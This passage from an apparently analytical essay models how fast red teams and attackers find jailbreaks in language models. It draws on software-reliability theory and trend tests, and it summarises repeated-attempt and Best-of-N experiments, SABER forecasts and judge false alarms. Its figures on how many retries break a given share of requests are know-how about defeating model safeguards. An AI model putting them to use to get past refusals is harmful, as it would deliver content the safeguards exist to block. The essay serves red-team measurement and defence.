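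Depletion is harder to detect when searchers steadily improve or tire. At first, depletion lowers the logarithm of the rate in nearly a straight line, and so does a steady loss of skill or effort. Only the slight curvature of the depletion line distinguishes the two, so the number of finds needed to detect depletion grows as N^(4/5) instead of N^(2/3). Berchenko therefore recommends recording effort directly, so that the analyst doesn't have to estimate its trend from the same waits between finds.

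Even when the supply is inexhaustible and the rate is constant, the estimate is finite half the time, so a finite estimate doesn't prove that the supply is limited. Berchenko argues for reporting a confidence set that may extend to infinity rather than capping it at a chosen number, since a cap adds no information.

### Unequal jailbreaks and an uncertain supply

Bev Littlewood's model of 1981 combines heterogeneity with depletion. Each of the N faults has its own discovery rate, drawn from a gamma distribution. A fault that has escaped t hours of searching has an average rate of a/(b + t), by the earlier calculation, so after i finds the total is

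(N − i) · a/(b + t).

This rate drops at every find. It also falls gradually between finds, because the longer the remaining faults stay hidden, the harder to find they seem. Repair is again immediate and perfect, but early repairs lower the rate more than late ones because searchers tend to find the easy faults first.

The table compares ten jailbreaks that all have a rate of 0.01 per hour with ten whose rates follow a gamma distribution with the same mean (a = 1/2, b = 50 hours). The figures are averages over many searches.

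| Hours searched | Equal rates: jailbreaks left | Equal rates: finds per hour | Unequal rates: jailbreaks left | Unequal rates: finds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.090 | 9.1 | 0.076 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 0.037 | 5.8 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 2.2 | 0.001 |

After 100 hours, the system with unequal rates has more jailbreaks left than the one with equal rates, but the red team finds them half as fast. A red team that assumed equal rates would conclude from the slowdown that few remained, and by 1,000 hours it would think it was finished while two jailbreaks remained. An attacker who works as the red team did would need about another 1,000 hours to find one of them.

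The Goel–Okumoto model also gives every jailbreak the same discovery rate, but it treats the total number as uncertain, so N is the expected number of faults rather than a fixed number (Pai 2013, *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*). The repair assumptions and the expected number of finds by time t, N(1 − exp(−ft)), are the same as under Jelinski–Moranda. The predictions differ once there is a record of the search, because the Goel–Okumoto rate at time t, Nf exp(−ft), doesn't depend on how many jailbreaks have been found. If N = 10 and f = 0.01 per hour, then after 100 hours the Goel–Okumoto model predicts an average of 3.7 more jailbreaks and a rate of 0.037 per hour, whatever the searchers have found. Under Jelinski–Moranda, one jailbreak remains and the rate is 0.01 if they have found nine, while all ten remain and the rate is 0.1 if they have found none.

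Finding more jailbreaks therefore lowers the expected number remaining under one model but does not change it under the other. Both models treat N and f as known. In practice, an analyst would revise them using the search record, which reduces the difference between the models but does not eliminate it.

The Littlewood–Verrall model doesn't include the total number of jailbreaks, so it can't estimate how many remain. It treats the wait for each discovery as exponential, with a rate drawn at random from a gamma distribution that shifts as repairs accumulate. Because each repair is followed by a new draw, the rate can rise, as it would if a repair made things worse. This may suit a developer who retrains the whole language model after each report.

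Nobody can say in advance which model will predict well. Pai quotes a warning from Littlewood and a co-author that there is "no universally acceptable model", and adds that models with similar assumptions often give different results for the same failure data. Sometimes they all make the same wrong prediction.

### A worst-case limit

If the distribution of rates is unknown, it is still possible to ask how bad it could be. The software-safety researchers Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, start from a single fault with rate r. It survives T hours of searching with probability exp(−rT), so its expected contribution to the rate after that is r · exp(−rT). A fault with a high rate contributes little because somebody has almost certainly found it, and one with a low rate contributes little because it rarely shows itself. The contribution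 is greatest at r = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. Adding up N faults gives

expected discovery rate after T hours ≤ N/(eT).

For ten jailbreaks and 1,000 hours of searching, the limit is 10/2,718, or about 0.0037 finds per hour (one per 272 hours). For 1,000 jailbreaks it is 0.37 per hour. At 100 hours, the equal-rate system in the table is exactly at the limit, because each of its jailbreaks has the worst possible rate, 1/T. The unequal-rate system's find rate is about half the limit, since its jailbreaks can't all have the worst rate at once. The limit is generally somewhat too pessimistic. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the limit would be about four times too high. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive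 a less pessimistic limit for log-normal rates.

They also tried the theory on a set of three programs with 31 known faults. Most of the observed times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum. But they knew the number of faults, N, from the testing itself, and anyone using the limit to make a prediction has to supply N beforehand. Software engineers can guess N from a program's length. Jailbreaks have no obvious equivalent, and their number depends partly on what counts as a separate method.

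Unlike the 3/T limit, which applies only when a search finds nothing, N/(eT) is the same however many jailbreaks the search finds. It is also a limit on an average over possible outcomes, so the rate in a particular system can be higher. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) gives an example with one fault that has the worst rate, 1/T. After T hours, there is a 37% chance that the fault is still there and the rate is still 1/T, and a 63% chance that it is gone and the rate is zero.

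The same paper calculates the worst-case chance of a further period without a failure. If a system started with one jailbreak and searchers spent 1,000 hours on it, the chance of another 1,000 hours without a find is at least 75%, compared with 50% under the flat prior after a clean search. The minimum drops to 24% if the system started with five jailbreaks, and to about 6% if it started with ten.

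The limit assumes that developers fix every fault as soon as it appears, without affecting the others. If each fault has to appear d times before they fix it, the limit becomes Nd/(eT). Reaching the same limit would therefore take three times as much searching if developers needed three reports to fix each jailbreak.

The rates must also stay constant, so the searchers must keep working in the same way. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program with several modes of use and conclude that the failure rate will jump whenever users enter a new mode, because they have spent no time there. Similarly, if a red team spends 1,000 hours on one family of methods and then thinks of another, T restarts from zero for any jailbreaks that only the new family can reach.

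## How to test a record of finds for memory

Theory gives several reasons to expect a falling discovery rate, but an analyst needs the record of a search to tell whether its rate fell. The right test depends on the kind of record. If many people or programs search separately, each stopping at a first find, the analyst can study the distribution of their waiting times. If one campaign yields a series of finds, the analyst can check whether the gaps between them grow.

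### Comparing two equal stretches of search

Let S(t) be the share of searches still without a find after t hours or attempts. If the wait is memoryless, then

S(2t) = S(t)^2,

because the searches that get through the first t hours must get through the next t at the same rate. If 60 searches out of 100 are still without a find after ten hours, about 36 should be without one after twenty. More than 36 suggests that the rate fell, and fewer suggests that it rose.

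The earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard requests fails this check. After ten attempts, 51% of the requests remain unanswered. If the wait were memoryless, 26% would remain unanswered after twenty, but the actual figure is 41%.

The check has to hold at every t, because a rate that fell and then rose could still pass at a single t. *Tests based on characterizations, and their efficiencies* (2017) explains that, apart from some irregular cases, only the exponential distribution passes at every t. The statistician Angus turned this into a formal test. Against the most common kind of rising or falling rate, its efficiency is 0.158, where 1 is the best possible, compared with 0.943 for an older test by Moran. Angus's test therefore needs about six times as many waits as Moran's to give equally strong evidence of a slight departure from a constant rate.

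Moran's statistic is the average of ln(wait/mean wait), plus 0.577. It is close to zero for a large sample of exponentially distributed waits. A falling rate produces more very short waits, whose logarithms pull the statistic below zero.

### Including searches that stopped early

The share S(t) is easy to count only if every search runs until it finds a jailbreak or reaches time t. Suppose ten people search separately. Four find a jailbreak, after 5, 12, 20 and 40 hours. The other six stop without one, after 10, 15, 30, 50, 50 and 50 hours. Counting all six as still without a find at 40 hours gives 60%, but this assumes that the three who stopped before then would have found nothing if they had continued. Leaving those three out gives 43%, but this ignores the time they spent searching without a find.

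The Kaplan–Meier curve uses each search for exactly as long as it lasted. At each find, the analyst multiplies the curve by the share of running searches that did not end there:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all find times up to t,

where d is the number of finds at that time and n is the number of searches still running just before it.

| Time of find (hours) | Searches still running | Kaplan–Meier estimate of S |
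|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.49 |

If the wait were memoryless, S(20) = 0.66 would imply S(40) = 0.43. The estimate of S(40) is slightly higher, at 0.49. A falling rate would produce a difference in this direction, but the estimate's standard error is about 0.19, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, applied the method to language models. He sent each prompt up to ten times, unchanged and in a new conversation each time, and treated prompts that never worked as censored. The discovery rate at attempt t is the drop in the survival curve at t divided by the curve's height just before t. Topol found that this rate fell for one of three models and stayed roughly constant for the other two.

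The method assumes that the reason a search stops is unrelated to how close it was to a find, which Topol lists as a limitation. This assumption holds if everyone stops at the same preset limit, but human searchers often stop because they have run out of ideas. The curve treats them as if they would have done as well as the people who carried on, so it makes jailbreaks look easier to find than they are.

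### The Weibull shape

A fitted curve can summarise the change in the rate with one number. The Weibull distribution adds a shape parameter k to the exponential:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), with discovery rate (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k − 1),

where λ sets the time scale. The rate falls during the search if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. With k = 0.7, for example, it halves each time the search becomes ten times as long. Doubling t multiplies (t/λ)^k by 2^k, so S(2t) = S(t)^(2^k), which reduces to the square only when k = 1.

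The test result can depend on which events are counted. In *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, Shaffer and Voicu (2026) fitted a Weibull distribution to the time between the publication of a software flaw and its appearance in a US government catalogue of exploited flaws. For 1,362 flaws they estimated k = 0.605. When they added 131 flaws listed on the day of publication, k dropped to 0.514. Similarly, a red team that leaves out jailbreaks found in the first few minutes, because they seem too trivial to report, will make its discovery rate look steadier than it was.

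A small record gives only a very rough estimate of k. *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Weibull distribution with reduced bias* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2022) gives a formula from which the variance of the estimate is about 6k²/(nπ²) for n completed waits. With ten waits, the standard error is √(6/(10π²)) ≈ 0.25 times k. The 95% interval, calculated on a logarithmic scale, runs from about 0.6 to 1.6 times the estimate (exp(±1.96 × 0.247)).

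If ten waits give a shape estimate of exactly 1, the true discovery rate might still be falling by more than half, or quadrupling, with each tenfold increase in search time. With 100 waits, the interval around that estimate narrows to 0.86–1.17. An 80% chance of detecting a shape of 0.7 requires nearly 40 completed waits.

The estimate also tends to be too high. In Makalic and Schmidt's simulations with ten completed waits, it was 17% too high on average, enough to make a true shape of 0.85 look like a constant rate. Their correction removes nearly all of this bias. Censoring increases the error further. When only about three searches in ten ended in a find, the mean squared error of the uncorrected estimate was four times as large as when all ten did.

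Even a reliable estimate below 1 does not explain why the rate fell. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, recounts Frank Proschan's 1963 study of air conditioning failures on 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. No aircraft showed a significant trend, and exponential waits between failures seemed to fit each one, but at different rates. When Proschan pooled the waits, the failure rate appeared to fall (p = 0.007), just as the success rate falls in a pool of easy and hard requests.

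A shape close to 1 can also be misleading if the record starts late, because the rate is almost constant once the easy prompts are gone. This happened after thirty attempts in the example of easy and hard requests, and at the end of the curves that Biroli described for finite sets of prompts.

### A trend test for successive finds

For a series of finds in one campaign, the classic check is the Laplace trend test. It relies on a property of constant rates that Lindqvist sets out: once the number of finds is known, their times are scattered as if someone had picked each moment at random from the whole campaign. If the campaign lasts T hours, a random moment has mean T/2 and standard deviation T/√12. The mean of n such moments has standard deviation T/√(12n), so the test statistic is

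U = (mean find time − T/2) / (T/√(12n)).

U is negative if the finds came early, as they would with a falling rate, and positive if they came late. At the usual 5% level, the analyst rejects a constant rate if U is below −1.96 or above 1.96.

Suppose a red team makes eight finds in 100 hours, at a mean time of 35 hours. Then

U = (35 − 50) / (100/√96) = −15/10.2 ≈ −1.5.

A constant rate would produce a value at least this far from zero about 14% of the time, so the test does not reject it. With eight finds, the test would reject a constant rate only if the mean find time were below 30 hours or above 70. With fifteen finds, a mean of 35 hours would be enough to reject it.

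Failing to reject a constant rate does not confirm it. A rate that fell by a fixed percentage every hour, to about 15% of its starting value, would also give an expected mean of 35 hours. The rate could fall that far if the system had nine or ten equally findable jailbreaks and the team had already found eight. The Laplace test would detect such a fall only about 30% of the time. The eight finds are therefore compatible with either a nearly exhausted supply of jailbreaks or an unlimited one.

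The formula assumes that the team fixed the length of the campaign in advance. If the team instead stopped at its last find, that find carries no information about the trend, so the analyst should set T to the time of the last find and leave that find out of both the mean and n.

Finds may also come in bursts, for instance because one discovery leads to several more, and a few bursts early or late in a campaign can look like a trend. The Lewis–Robinson test corrects for this by dividing U by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between finds (their standard deviation divided by their mean). This coefficient is 1 for exponential gaps and larger when finds come in bursts. A U of −2.2 would reject a constant rate, but if the coefficient is 1.5, the corrected value is about −1.5, which would not.

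The Laplace test can also miss a strong pattern that reverses direction. In *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data*, Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2018) analysed 36 failures of a loading machine in a Swedish mine over 2,000 hours. The four successive 500-hour periods had 10, 5, 8 and 13 failures. Early and late failures largely offset each other, so U was 0.605, too small to show a trend. A variant of the test that measures how far events lie from the midpoint found a significant trend. The average distance was 608 hours, compared with the 500 expected at a constant rate. They recommend an Anderson–Darling test when the analyst does not know whether to expect a one-way trend or a reversal, because it can detect both.

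### Opposite trends that cancel

Unlike a reversal, depletion and learning that act at the same time may leave no pattern in the record.

Suppose a system has ten jailbreaks and a beginner finds each one at a rate of 0.01 per hour, for a total rate of 0.1. By the time the searchers have found five, practice has doubled their rate for each of the others to 0.02, so the total is still 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. If practice offsets every find in this way, all the waits have the same mean, and no test on the times alone can show that half the jailbreaks have been found. A beginner who started now would have a total rate of only 0.05, so a forecast of 0.1 would be too high for that person.

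Repairs can combine with learning in the same way. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) considers players who attack each other's AI systems and also defend their own. It hypothesizes that players will change their defences after a breach, so the same family of attack should work less often against them. But a breached player can also learn a working attack from the log and use it on others. A breach can therefore lower the rate of discoveries against that player and raise the rate of discoveries by that player, and a record that pools all the players mixes the two effects.

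In Proschan's aircraft data, differences between aircraft hid an effect of age. Lindqvist reports a later analysis that gave each aircraft its own failure rate and found that the rate rose slightly with age (p = 0.022), although it had seemed to fall in the pooled data. This correction was possible only because there were 17 aircraft. Lindqvist writes that a single series of events is not really enough to distinguish heterogeneity from an effect of past events on the rate.

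### Choosing the clock

All of these tests need a measure of search effort, and the choice of measure can create a trend or hide one. In the following hypothetical campaign, a red team works by hand for 50 hours over five days. It then automates part of the work and spends another 50 hours over the next 55 days, sending queries three times as fast. The finds are evenly spaced within each phase.

| Measure of effort | First phase | Second phase | U |
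|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 12 finds in 12,000 | 36 finds in 36,000 | 0 |
| Person-hours | 12 finds in 50 | 36 finds in 50 | +3.0 |
| Calendar days | 12 finds in 5 | 36 finds in 55 | −2.0 |

The same 48 finds show a constant rate per query, a rising rate per hour and a falling rate per day, and all three descriptions are correct. A developer that bans users after a certain number of suspicious queries needs the rate per query, while one that wants to predict when the next report will arrive needs the rate per day. The analyst should choose the unit before looking at the finds, because afterwards it is easy to settle on whichever one gives the preferred answer.

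Query counts are a poor way to compare human and automated attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that automated attacks often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do before a first success, yet may still take less time. It adds that most attempts in an open competition may come from inexperienced contestants or from people repeatedly resubmitting the same input. Those attempts would make the success rate per query look low even if the best contestants were very good.

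Even a count of queries depends on which users are included. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. A different cut-off would have changed the number of attempts, and so the number of finds per attempt, but not the total number of finds.

### A proposed experiment to separate the causes

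Researchers cannot separate depletion from learning using only the times of finds, so an experiment has to vary the two independently. In the design proposed here, researchers would make two versions of the target, one untouched and one that had already been through a red-team search and the repairs that followed. They would keep the model and safeguards in each version fixed during the test, and randomly assign fresh and experienced searchers to the two versions. The numbers below are invented to match the example of ten jailbreaks.

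| Finds per hour | Untouched target | Searched and repaired target |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh searchers | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Experienced searchers | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The difference between the rows in either column measures learning, while the difference between the columns in either row measures depletion and repair together. An ordinary campaign starts with fresh searchers on an untouched target and ends with experienced searchers on a repaired one, so its record would show 0.10 at both ends and discovery would appear memoryless. The full table would also show whether repairs hinder experienced searchers more than fresh ones, as they might if the repairs blocked the methods the experienced searchers had practised. To separate depletion from repair, testers could add a target that had been searched but not repaired, and not count known jailbreaks on it.

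Experience is the hardest part to control. Sharma and colleagues asked applicants to their bounty whether they were newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bug hunters, but comparing these groups would not isolate learning, because full-time hunters may have been more talented to begin with. It would be better to recruit one group and choose at random who gets to practise first. If they practised on the target itself, they could resubmit what they had found. Practising on a different system avoids this, but it misses whatever people learn about one particular target.

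The researchers would log each person's queries, active hours and dates, and everyone would stop after the same number of hours. Every group would need the same target requests, or the analysis would have to allow for differences in difficulty. In *Helpful to a Fault*, for example, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) counted how many attack strategies a program tried before an AI agent first completed a harmful task. To compare languages, they used a Cox model that allows for difficulty by giving each task its own discovery rate, which can rise or fall as the search goes on. Changing the language multiplies that rate by a constant. The same model could estimate a multiplier for experience and another for repair.

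If rates are constant within each group, a simpler comparison will do. Pandey and colleagues describe the most powerful test for whether one such rate is higher than another. When two groups work equal hours at the same rate, each find is equally likely to come from either group. Experienced searchers would then make at least eight of twelve finds 19% of the time, so eight finds to fresh searchers' four would be only weak evidence that experienced searchers have a higher rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the rate, the experiment would need nearly 60 finds.

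Cunningham and colleagues recorded a rate of one high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours. At that rate, 60 finds would take more than 100,000 hours, so the experiment is practical only with a weaker system, a lower threshold for a find or automated searchers. Researchers can also copy automated searchers and erase what they have learned, which allows an exact comparison between fresh and experienced searchers.

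Two studies with automated attackers come close to parts of this design. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compares a frozen defender with two updated during the attack, but does not test each one against both fresh and experienced attackers. *RvB* (2026) tests the safeguards from each of four rounds of attack and repair against the attacks from every round. It replays old attacks, so its results show whether known attacks still work rather than how long it takes to find a new one.

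## Experiments that repeat the same attempt

The experiments most like rolling a die keep the target unchanged and start every attempt afresh, so no attempt can build on an earlier one. They are easy to run on language models because a program can send the same request thousands of times. Their results fit a simple picture in which each request has its own fixed chance of success, the chances differ enormously between requests, and the pooled discovery rate falls as the easy requests succeed and leave the pool.

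### Ten attempts at each of sixty requests

Topol's experiment with repeated prompts used 60 harmful requests from HarmBench, 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. It tested three small models: Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. These have three to four billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A program sent each request up to ten times, always in a new conversation, and stopped at the first jailbreak.

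A larger AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the answers. Refusals, incoherent replies and general background information counted as failures. An answer counted as a jailbreak if it fulfilled the request, or if it declined but still supplied specific steps towards the same goal. Topol tested the judge on 749 cases that people had already labelled. The judge's grade matched the human label in 76.5% of cases, differed in 17.1% and was inconclusive in the rest.

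In the table, S(5) and S(10) are the shares of requests still without a jailbreak after five and ten attempts. If the wait for a jailbreak were memoryless, S(10) would equal S(5)². The numbers of jailbreaks are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | S(5) | Memoryless prediction for S(10) | Observed S(10) | Jailbreaks in attempts 1–5 | Jailbreaks in attempts 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
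| Phi-3 Mini | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 26 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 2 | 2 |

Phi-3 Mini clearly fails the check. Jailbreaks succeeded on 26 of the 60 requests within the first five attempts, but on only 5 of the remaining 34 in the next five. If the success rate were constant, a split this lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time.

Qwen 3 matches the memoryless prediction almost exactly, but four jailbreaks are too few to be strong evidence. Even if its discovery rate had halved after the fifth attempt, at least two of the four would have come in the second half about 40% of the time. Topol describes Llama 3.2's rate as largely constant too. Five of Llama 3.2's six jailbreaks came in the first half, an early lean like Phi-3 Mini's, but a constant rate would put at least five of six there about one time in eight.

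Topol also gives a median time to jailbreak of two attempts for Phi-3 Mini, but this seems to cover only the requests that eventually worked. The median over all 60 requests must be at least six attempts, because more than half still had not worked after five.

### Different requests or a weakening model

Topol's paper, whose title refers to "safety degradation under repeated attacks", suggests that Phi-3 Mini's guardrails weaken during the first six attempts, and that resetting the conversation in that period could make the model more robust. But the program already reset the conversation before every attempt, so the model had no access to its earlier answers. The model ran on a laptop, and nobody retrained it during the test. It was therefore as likely to give an unsafe answer to a request on the sixth attempt as on the first.

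Phi-3 Mini's falling discovery rate also doesn't fit degradation, since a model that weakened under attack would have a rising rate. In Topol's definitions, a rising rate indicates "wear-out" and a falling rate indicates "infant mortality", meaning that whatever survives the early attempts will probably survive later ones.

A mixture of easy and hard requests produces this fall, and the three categories differ in difficulty. Within five attempts, Phi-3 Mini had complied with 15 of the 20 misinformation requests, 7 of the 20 on general harm and 4 of the 20 on illegal activities. Giving each category its own constant rate raises the prediction for S(10) from 0.32 to about 0.375, a third of the way to the observed 0.48. Differences between requests within a category could easily account for the rest of the gap.

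The best defence depends on the explanation. If long exposure made a model easier to jailbreak, cutting conversations short would help. If some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, the pooled risk is highest on the first attempt, and a developer would do better to find the easy requests and train the model to refuse them. Keeping interactions brief would prevent few of Phi-3 Mini's jailbreaks, because 26 of the 31 came within five attempts. Topol nevertheless suggests that a model like this, with a rapidly falling rate, may suit brief, monitored interactions.

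Topol's program stopped at the first jailbreak, so it recorded only one wait per request and could not measure each request's chance of success directly. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, came closer by putting each of 876 harmful requests to four models 20 times. The runs varied the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A judge graded each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

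One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 83% of the time overall. If every request had the same 83% chance of refusal, only about 2.5% of them would have been refused all 20 times. But 68% of the requests received the same grade all 20 times. Five of the 20 runs used a temperature of zero, which makes the answers nearly identical, but counting those five as one run raises the expected share of requests refused every time only to about 5%.

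Subject matter explained some of the difference. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers received the same grade. By that measure, 89% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

A single request's chance of success depends on the model's settings. At temperature zero, 5.1% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B received different grades across five seeds, compared with 23.6% at temperature one. So a discovery rate measured at one temperature may not apply at another.

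### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Topol's ten attempts show that Phi-3 Mini's rate fell, but not how much further it would have fallen. At least two very different mixtures fit the results. In one, 32 of the requests each succeed with probability 0.28 and the other 28 never succeed. In the other, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.25 and β = 0.88, so many are close to zero but none is exactly zero. Both mixtures give about 26 jailbreaks in the first five attempts and 5 in the next five. If the program had continued to 100 attempts, it would have found about one more jailbreak under the first mixture and about twelve more under the second.

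Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran longer tests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, making up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. The success rate grew roughly as a power law with the number of attempts, reaching 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time. Forecasts of the final success rate based on the first 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

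*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* introduces a method called SABER, which uses the paper's power law for Beta-distributed chances to make such forecasts from shorter tests. An analyst makes n attempts at every request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that best explain the counts. If a share u of requests is still unbroken after n attempts, the forecast for a larger number N is

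share unbroken after N attempts ≈ u · (n/N)^α.

To test SABER, the researchers ran three automated attackers against two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and graded the results with two judges, which gave twelve combinations of attacker, model and judge. Each attacker made 10,000 independent attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests. The researchers then drew 100 results per request at random and used only those to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. The table shows four of the twelve combinations, all graded by GPT-4.1-mini.

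| Attacker and target | Unbroken after 100 attempts | SABER's forecast for 1,000 | Observed after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| Best-of-N against GPT-4.1-mini | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| Best-of-N against Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 11% | 12% |
| Jailbreak-R1 against Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 9% | 7% |

Over all twelve combinations, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which took each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success, was off by 12.04 points. It treated any request that had failed 100 times as impossible to jailbreak, so its forecasts of the share still unbroken after 1,000 attempts were almost the same as the share unbroken after 100.

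A memoryless model with a single rate for all requests errs in the opposite direction, and by more. When ADV-LLM attacked GPT-4.1-mini, 41% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts. If every request had the same constant chance of being broken on each attempt, the proportion unbroken after 1,000 attempts would have been 0.41^10, or about 0.01%, which is less than one request. The observed proportion was 28%, or about 44 requests.

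The rate falls in this way only if the attacker keeps trying the same request. The SABER paper also considers an attacker who picks a new request at random for every attempt. Each attempt then has the same chance of success, α/(α + β), so the wait for the first jailbreak is exactly geometric. For ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted chance is about 23%. Twenty attempts, each at a randomly chosen request, would all fail about 0.5% of the time, compared with about half the time if all twenty were at one randomly chosen request. The wait is therefore memoryless for an attacker who will accept any forbidden answer, but an attacker who wants a particular answer has reason to expect a longer remaining wait after every failure.

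SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break a given share of requests. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted that one attacker would need 466 attempts to break 95% of the requests, and the true number was 484. In another case, it predicted 382, and the true number was 320.

Its remaining errors more often understate the attacker's success than overstate it, and understating it is more dangerous for a developer. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in only nine of the twelve combinations. Some of the other three had unusually many requests that nearly always or nearly never succeeded, which a Beta distribution may not capture well.

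The number of requests can matter more than the number of attempts at each when estimating α. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already fitted a Beta distribution to success counts in this way, for mathematics and programming problems as well as jailbreaks. They explain why the more obvious method, fitting a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic axes, works badly. Each point on the curve reuses the attempts behind the earlier points, so their errors are not independent. A short test may also cover only the early part of the curve, before it reaches the slope that matters for large numbers of attempts. In their tests, straight lines often predicted success rates above 100%. Like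 SABER, their method requires each request to have a fixed chance of success, which they note excludes attackers who adapt to earlier answers.

Biroli tested SABER's formula for longer, with 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two Qwen models. When the formula was fitted to the first 100 attempts, its estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. Biroli's own statistical model, which replaces the Beta distribution of chances with a log-normal one, was off by a factor of about 1.2.

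The measured exponent of the power law also rose, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The switch to an exponential came later in larger random subsets of the requests, which supports Biroli's view that the test set's finite size causes the switch. Both SABER's model and Biroli's give each request its own constant chance of success per attempt, rather than a single rate for all requests.

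### Judging errors and the meaning of a success

All of these waiting times depend on a judge's decision about when a jailbreak has happened. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. In single attempts, none of the 50 had succeeded. After 100 attempts, the share that had succeeded at least once depended on who was judging:

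| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Search for stock refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model scoring how specific and convincing the answer was | 50% |
| Informal check by a person | about 42% |

Some of the answers that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. The first judge accepted any answer without a refusal phrase, so with 100 answers per request, at least one always passed.

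Repeating an attempt gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will record a jailbreak within 100 attempts for 63% of requests that never truly succeed. Over Topol's ten attempts, the same error rate would produce about 6 false jailbreaks from 60 requests, as many as the judge found for Llama 3.2 and more than it found for Qwen 3. Topol checked the judge against people but does not report how many of the disagreements were false alarms. False alarms at a steady rate are also memoryless, so the nearly constant rate for Qwen 3 could partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

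The judge's false alarms matter most for the hardest requests, because their true chances of success may be far smaller than the judge's error rate. The judge will eventually record a success even for a request that can never succeed, and the pooled rate will level off at the rate of false alarms. In the SABER experiment, after 1,000 Best-of-N attempts against Llama 3.1 8B, 12% of requests remained unbroken according to one judge and 2.5% according to the other.

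Biroli had people review 500 answers from one of the Qwen models without showing them the automated verdicts. The reviewers found harm in only 14% of the answers that one automated judge had flagged as jailbreaks, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. Under the stricter labels, as many as 43 of the 400 requests were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts. Biroli's model predicted the results of the long tests well with either set of labels, so the evidence that some requests are easier to break than others holds under both judges. However, the choice of judge affects the estimated chances of success and any forecast of how long an attacker would need.

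Most of the models in these experiments have between three and twelve billion parameters and are far less capable than current leading models. The experiments also leave out bans. Once a public service blocks a user for repeatedly sending the same harmful request, that user's later attempts have no chance of success. The constant chance per request describes a model that answers every time, as a downloaded model does on the attacker's own computer.

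These experiments also don't measure how quickly people find new jailbreak methods, because the same method, asking again, worked for all 31 requests that succeeded on Phi-3 Mini.

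## Experiments in which the attacker learns

A program that repeats the same request makes no use of its earlier attempts. People usually read each refusal, guess what caused it and change the next attempt, so their chance of success depends on what they have already tried.

A guessing game shows how much learning can shorten a search. Someone has to guess a secret number between 1 and 1,000. If they guess at random and keep no record, each guess succeeds with probability 1/1,000, and the number of guesses they need is geometric with a mean of 1,000. If they cross off the numbers they have tried, the mean falls to about 500. If a friend also tells them after each miss whether the number is higher or lower, they can guess the middle of the remaining range each time, which takes about nine guesses on average and never more than ten.

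With those hints, the discovery rate is 0.1% on the first guess and roughly doubles with every miss, reaching 34% on the ninth guess and 100% on the tenth. The rate rises because the player remembers the earlier hints, so a second player who starts on the same number without the first player's notes is back at 0.1%.

### Information leaked per query

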